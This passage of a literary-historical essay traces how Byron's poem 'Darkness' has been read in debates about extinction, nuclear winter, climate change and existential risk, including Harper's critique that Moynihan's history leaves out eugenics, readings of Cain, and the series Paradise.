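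Torres is right about the poem but probably too strict about the science. Buffon had based his prediction of a frozen earth on experiments, and in 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande had calculated the chance of a comet hitting us. Both men were wrong in detail, but their arguments were serious. Torres could answer that neither convinced most scientists, whereas the second law of thermodynamics did. In that case, scientists first agreed on a threat in the 1850s, but the first serious argument for one came decades earlier. Torres also says that the idea of permanent extinction entered Western thought only in the nineteenth century, but d'Holbach had described it in the 1770s.

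Heat death gave writers a reason for the sun to fail, which Byron had lacked, though it would fail over millions of years rather than suddenly, as in his poem. In 1870 the American geologist Alexander Winchell wrote of the day "when the last man shall gaze upon the frozen Earth". The image dates from the age of Byron and Campbell, but Winchell was writing as a scientist and meant it as a prediction.

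### An objection to the story of progress

Asking who came first assumes that there was something to discover, and Moynihan thinks there was. In his timeline, he calls the realization that humans could go extinct "perhaps one of our crowning achievements", because only people who know what is at stake can take responsibility for it. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's *X-Risk*, Harper (2021) objects that Moynihan makes the history neater than it was, and says that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages.

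Harper objects that eugenicists were among the people who worried most about human extinction. He says Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) did more than any other text in English to change thinking on the subject, by presenting extinction as an ordinary result of slow changes and therefore something people might foresee and prevent. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, launched the eugenics movement in 1883, and many of his followers argued that controlled breeding would save civilization or the species. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whom Moynihan admires, proposed growing embryos outside the womb. Harper says Moynihan connects this proposal with later feminism but leaves out that Haldane meant it as a tool of eugenics. Harper also cites a 1928 lecture in which a doctor, Charles Bond, compared the "biologically feeble" poor to cancer cells and said that society should welcome the extinction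 of "the degenerate race".

The omission is serious in a book that presents concern for humanity's future as a moral advance. In his timeline entry for 1859, Moynihan notes that fears of degeneration came to eclipse fears of extinction, but not what people proposed to do about degeneration. Harper is careful not to accuse present-day researchers of sharing Bond's views, and his argument would not support the accusation.

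Harper's evidence begins more than forty years after "Darkness", so it does not change the order in which people had the idea. But it makes the poem harder to treat as a first step towards wisdom. Knowing that humanity could end helps nobody in the poem, and people who learn it may decide to protect everyone or may decide that some people are the danger.

### What Byron believed

If Byron had discovered the idea of human extinction in 1816, his later work should show it. In his play *Cain* (1821), Lucifer takes Cain on a journey through space and shows him the phantoms of beings who lived on earth before humans. They were "intelligent, good, great, and glorious", far superior to Adam. Cain asks whether they perished. "Yes, from their earth," Lucifer replies, "as thou wilt fade from thine." He says that a violent "disorder of the elements" destroyed them, and that such disasters, "though rare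 in time, are frequent in eternity".

Thiria-Meulemans reads the play alongside "Darkness" as a work in which humanity ends as a matter of fact and not as a punishment. Byron's note to the preface gives her some support, since it says he partly adopted Cuvier's theory of past catastrophes. But Cuvier was talking about animals, and Byron added the glorious earlier race, which his preface calls "a poetical fiction" to help Lucifer make his case.

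*Cain* is also a more religious work than this reading suggests. God exists in it, and Lucifer blames him for the destruction, saying that "he makes but to destroy". Lucifer also complains that God is so wretched in his solitude that he must "create, and re-create". He tells Cain that his soul must live for ever, even after the earth has ceased to exist. These lines are not safe evidence of what Byron thought, since the speaker is the devil and wants something from Cain. But within the play, new worlds replace those that end, and people's souls outlast them all.

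This looks like the old cycle of Xenophanes, but in that cycle what comes back is as valuable as what was lost. In *Cain* the first race never comes back, and the humans who replace it are worse. Lucifer expects them to go on getting worse, down to a "sixty-thousandth generation" in "dull damp degeneracy". Each extinction is therefore permanent for the race that suffers it, though intelligent life continues in a poorer form. Byron had given up part of the belief that value is indestructible, since he no longer assumed that an equally valuable race would replace the lost one, but he still supposed that some intelligent race would.

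Byron's play *Cain* even hints at the indifferent universe that Moynihan finds in Mary Shelley. Cain looks up at the stars and asks whether they will die too. Lucifer answers, "Perhaps, but long outlive both thine and thee," and Cain is glad because the stars are so lovely.

In "Darkness" nothing replaces our world, but Byron's later writing and conversation suggest that he still expected destroyed worlds to be replaced. In the ninth canto of *Don Juan* (1823), he jokes that our world will one day be buried "like all the worlds before", and that its new inhabitants will dig up the enormous bones of George IV and wonder what such animals ate. Thomas Medwin, a friend who wrote down Byron's conversation in 1822, reports him predicting that a comet will destroy the earth, "as it often has been and will be destroyed". According to Medwin, Byron also wondered whether people might fight off the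 comet by using steam power to tear up mountains and throw them at it. Beard and Torres treat this as an early proposal for planetary defence.

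## How has the poem been used in debates about threats to humanity?

Byron imagined threats from outside humanity, a failing sun and a comet. Most people who have since applied "Darkness" to real dangers have worried about disasters that humans might cause, beginning with nuclear war.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a paper in *Science* on how a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would affect the climate. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), they found that nuclear explosions start fires that send sooty smoke into the stratosphere, which could lower temperatures dramatically over much of the earth for months. This cold and darkness became known as nuclear winter.

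Moynihan writes in The Conversation that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, used Byron's poem to illustrate how severe a nuclear winter would be. He names no author, article or issue. He dates the item to "almost 150 years" after the poem, which would be the mid-1960s, well before the 1983 paper on nuclear winter. He probably meant almost 170 years, since he also mentions rising Cold War tensions, which fits the early 1980s. Or the magazine may have quoted the poem in the 1960s when discussing nuclear war in general, and Moynihan added the term "nuclear winter" himself. Without the original item, we can't tell what the magazine took from Byron.

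There is better evidence for a speech by Michael Foot, who led Britain's Labour Party in the early 1980s and wanted the country to give up its nuclear weapons. Bate, who heard the speech, writes in *The Song of the Earth* (2002) that Foot quoted the lines beginning "The world was void" and praised Byron as a prophet who knew that war would end in a global winter. Foot later wrote a biography of Byron, *The Politics of Paradise*, and Learning on Screen's *Michael Foot on Lord Byron* (1988) lists an interview about it.

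The recollection may conflate two things. Labour replaced Foot as leader in October 1983 and the *Science* paper came out that December, so if he was still leader, he was probably not relying on it. He could have come across the idea earlier, since Paul Crutzen and John Birks had warned in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could bring twilight at noon.

Foot's reading reverses the poem's order of events. In "Darkness" the sun goes out first, people burn their cities because it is already dark, and war starts again afterwards. In a nuclear winter, war comes first and the burning cities cause the darkness. Foot could make the poem fit by quoting only from the end, where everything is dead and the cause no longer matters. But Byron also goes furthest beyond the science at the end. Smoke eventually falls out of the air, and the 1983 paper predicted months of cold, not a permanent night.

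The poem does have a physical connection with nuclear winter, because the gloom of 1816 came from particles in the stratosphere, as the gloom of a nuclear winter would. An article on nuclear winter in Peace Magazine compares Tambora with recent wildfires in Australia and Canada, whose smoke also rose into the stratosphere, and mentions "Darkness" as one of the works the eruption inspired. This use is more modest than Foot's and easier to defend, because it treats the poem as a response to a mild version of the same process. The match is still imperfect, because volcanic sulphate mostly reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs it and warms the surrounding air, which can carry the smoke higher and keep it up for longer.

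Scientists had little need of Byron's poem. When Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, set out what the nuclear winter findings meant for policy, he opened with warnings from the physicists Edward Teller, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. Research on nuclear winter slowed after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s, when India and Pakistan were enlarging their arsenals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) discussed whether any nuclear war could be relied on to stay below the threshold for a nuclear winter, and whether talk of such limited wars makes nuclear weapons more likely to be used. The poem doesn't help with the question about thresholds, because Byron's sun goes out completely.

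### Climate change

Bate enjoyed Foot's speech as a lover of Romantic poetry, but as a critic he thought the poem could not really be about nuclear winter. He was also dissatisfied with the 1986 Oxford edition of Byron, whose note on "Darkness" mostly lists books Byron might have drawn on. He instead traced the poem to the summer of 1816, first in the essay "Living with the Weather" (1996) and again in the book.

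One of Bate's best pieces of evidence is a letter of 29 July 1816, in which Byron complained to the poet Samuel Rogers of "stupid mists – fogs – rains – and perpetual density". Byron joked that Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, must have taken charge of heaven's foreign affairs as well. Bate takes the joke as a sign that Byron saw no firm line between politics and the weather. Harvest records also support Bate. Economic historians grade Swiss harvests of the period from one (worst) to six, and 1816 scored one. The next good year was 1819, which scored six.

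He draws on this, and on the French thinkers Bruno Latour and Michel Serres, to argue against the modern habit of studying nature and society as if they were separate. Grain prices, riots and at least one famous poem all depended on a volcano, so critics who ignore the weather will misunderstand the politics. The argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on Byron having foreseen anything.

But Bate then says that the nuclear fears of the Cold War now seem distant, while a world without seasons, plants or trees seems near. Although he doubts Foot's prophecy, he concludes that Byron can be reclaimed as a prophet of "ecocide", the destruction of the natural world. Nuclear fears have since returned, which suggests that what readers think "Darkness" prophesies depends mainly on when they read it.

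Ecocide also requires a culprit, and no one in the poem causes the darkness. People do burn the last forests, but without sunlight the trees would have died anyway. Popular writers who apply the poem to climate change tend to notice the difficulty but make the comparison anyway. Vice recommends it as a portrait of climate disaster while acknowledging that the trigger is purely solar. *Byron's Climate Change Nightmare*, a post on the blog Better Living through Beowulf, points out that Byron's climate gets colder, not warmer.

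Some writers in Byron's circle, or known to it, came closer than he did to the modern concern with human effects on the environment. *Romantic Disaster Ecology* quotes Percy Shelley in 1813 on "the putrid atmosphere of crowded cities" and the fumes of chemical processes. Higgins (2017), in *British Romanticism, Climate Change, and the Anthropocene*, notes that Buffon, whose prediction of a frozen future Shelley found gloomy, was rather optimistic about people's power to change the climate. The idea of man-made climate change was therefore in print, in a hopeful form, decades before 1816, but nothing like it appears in "Darkness".

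A teaching page from Smith College presents the poem as a picture of what may happen if nobody acts to limit the damage from modern climate change, though it expresses the hope that the horrors Byron describes will not occur. The people in the poem have no way to limit the damage, so a reader who took the poem as a guide to climate policy would conclude that policy is useless.

Higgins's climate reading needs much less adjustment. He thinks Byron doubted that people would cooperate well in any environmental catastrophe. This is a claim about behaviour, so it could apply whether the cause is a dying sun or burning coal, and it can be tested against real events. The evidence from 1816 is mixed. Labourers took hostages at Ely, but Geneva's grain store and price controls prevented a famine. Higgins also notes that wealth and rank protected Byron and the Shelleys from the worst of the crisis.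 In "Darkness" Byron removes that protection, and palaces burn along with huts.

### Histories of existential risk

Historians of existential risk have mostly used the poem as a starting point. Moynihan's essay in The Conversation opens in 1950, with Fermi asking his colleagues over lunch why nobody has found any sign of extraterrestrials. It then turns to the worries of 2019, including a new climate report, a NASA rehearsal for an asteroid strike, and Elon Musk's warning that a self-improving AI could accidentally wipe out humanity. Then it goes back to 1816. Moynihan argues that research on such dangers continues a project of the Enlightenment, when people first realized that only their own efforts would secure the future. Byron matters to this history because his poem brought the idea of extinction to a wide public.

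The connection between the poem and AI is very loose. The passages in Moynihan's essay that come closest to current fears about AI concern Frankenstein's creature and Immanuel Kant's worry that a more intelligent offshoot of our species would push us aside. Direct uses of "Darkness" in writing about AI seem to be few, because the people in the poem are destroyed by the loss of the sun, not by something they built that has its own goals.

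*Everything Must Go* (2024), the journalist Dorian Lynskey's history of stories about the end of the world, also begins its secular account with Byron, then goes on to bombs, machines and pandemics. The poem suits that position because Byron never explains why the sun fails, so a writer can use it to introduce any later catastrophe without having to account for a different cause.

Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023) starts its account of fiction with Mary Shelley rather than Byron. A year later, Beard and Torres named Byron first among early thinkers about extinction by natural causes. The two choices are compatible because the histories have different subjects. Beard and Bronson are interested in people who tried to understand and reduce the dangers and to warn the public. Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which an inventor must decide what he owes to his creature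 and to everyone else, fits that history more obviously than a poem about an end nobody could prevent.

### Hurling mountains at a comet

Byron did imagine prevention, though, in his remark about the comet. Medwin reports it in *Conversations of Lord Byron* (1824) as a question, in which Byron compares people using steam to hurl mountains at the comet to the giants of Greek myth. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the passage as the epigraph to the chapter on natural risks in *The Precipice* (2020), a widely read book on existential risk.

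No one in "Darkness" tries to avert the disaster, and it is hard to see what they could do, whereas a comet would at least give some warning. Byron had also been talking about the future of steam power, whose development he thought had hardly begun, so his subject was what machines might one day do.

Even so, the remark is less hopeful than it looks as an epigraph. Byron expected the earth to be destroyed again, and in the myth the giants lose. He ends by supposing there will be "traditions of Titans again, and of wars with Heaven". Someone would have to be alive to pass these traditions on, but he doesn't say whether they would be descendants of the people who fought the comet or a new race that replaced them.

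The wording comes second-hand from Medwin, who published it after Byron's death. Byron's friend John Cam Hobhouse accused Medwin of many errors, but the cycle of destroyed worlds matches *Cain* and *Don Juan*, so Medwin probably got the substance right.

Others had similar ideas. According to The Conversation, the French diplomat Benoît de Maillet suggested huge engineering projects to prevent climate collapse as early as the 1720s. In the 1830s and 1840s, the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevskii imagined machines that would repel comets. Moynihan credits Odoevskii with being the first author to propose that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology, which makes him a closer precursor than Byron to modern writers on the dangers of bombs or AI.

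### *Paradise* and the word "precursor"

The American television series *Paradise*, created by Dan Fogelman and released in January 2025, uses "Darkness" in a story about a disaster that people made worse. Thiria-Meulemans examines its first season in detail. A volcano erupts under the Antarctic ice sheet and sends a wave northwards that may be 300 feet high. Global warming had thinned the ice above the volcano and "allowed the cork to pop". Governments then seize land and launch nuclear weapons. Some of the rich and powerful knew the disaster was coming and had built an underground city in Colorado for 25,000 people.

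The fifth episode takes its title, "In the Palaces of Crowned Kings", from line 11 of the poem. It opens with the president's father reading the first nine lines in voiceover while the tip of the Washington Monument sticks out of the sea. His mind is failing, and he says poetry is the only thing he can still follow from start to finish. His wife, a high-school teacher, used to say that "Darkness" was one of the few poems that made her pupils pay attention. At the end, he reads from "The world was void" to the last line while other characters try to rebel against the billionaires who built the shelter.

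Fogelman's series *Paradise* supplies the cause that Byron left out. It combines a volcano, climate change and nuclear war, all of which readers had been connecting with the poem since the 1980s. Its rulers also live comfortably underground, whereas Byron's have no such protection, and people burn even the thrones.

Thiria-Meulemans argues that works like this change the poem itself, or at least what readers can find in it. She borrows the idea from the American critic Harold Bloom, whose *The Anxiety of Influence* (1973) describes poets struggling against their predecessors. Bloom thought some later poets write so strongly that the earlier ones seem to be imitating them. He could no longer read one of Wallace Stevens's poems without hearing John Ashbery, who was almost fifty years younger. She says it has likewise become impossible to read "Darkness" as "anything else than a warning".

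She also describes the effect going wrong. The president in *Paradise* calls the shelter "Xanadu", after the palace in Coleridge's "Kubla Khan". When she reread that poem after watching the series, she found allusions to the series everywhere, which she admits is ridiculous. Her experience is useful evidence of how easily someone who knows a later work will find it in an earlier one. She suspects Bate of the same mistake, and asks whether he read his "prophet of ecocide" into Byron.

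"Impossible" is too strong, however. Vail and Vincent both wrote long after nuclear winter became famous, yet Vail reads the poem in light of the Bologna prophecy and Vincent in light of the grain shortage. Thiria-Meulemans herself doesn't hold to the claim, since she soon calls the poem an elegy that comforts readers by mourning the death of nature before it has happened. An elegy, unlike a warning, doesn't assume that there is still time to act.

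Her argument helps clarify the word "precursor", which people often use for the poem. When Vice calls "Darkness" "a Romantic-era precursor", it could mean that the poem influenced what came later, that it merely resembles it, or that the connection exists only in hindsight. The poem certainly influenced *Paradise*, where a character reads it aloud. Its influence on Foot was slighter. He knew the poem well and borrowed Byron's language, but the case against nuclear weapons didn't depend on it.

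There is no sign that "Darkness" influenced the science of nuclear winter, which came from models of smoke. The two are alike mainly in their cold and darkness. The climate change reading relies most on hindsight, since the poem's world gets colder rather than warmer and people don't cause the disaster. Moynihan and Lynskey can reasonably place Byron near the beginning of their histories of existential risk because he wrote early and many people read him. To show that he influenced the field, they would need evidence that its founders got the idea of extinction from him, or from someone who did.
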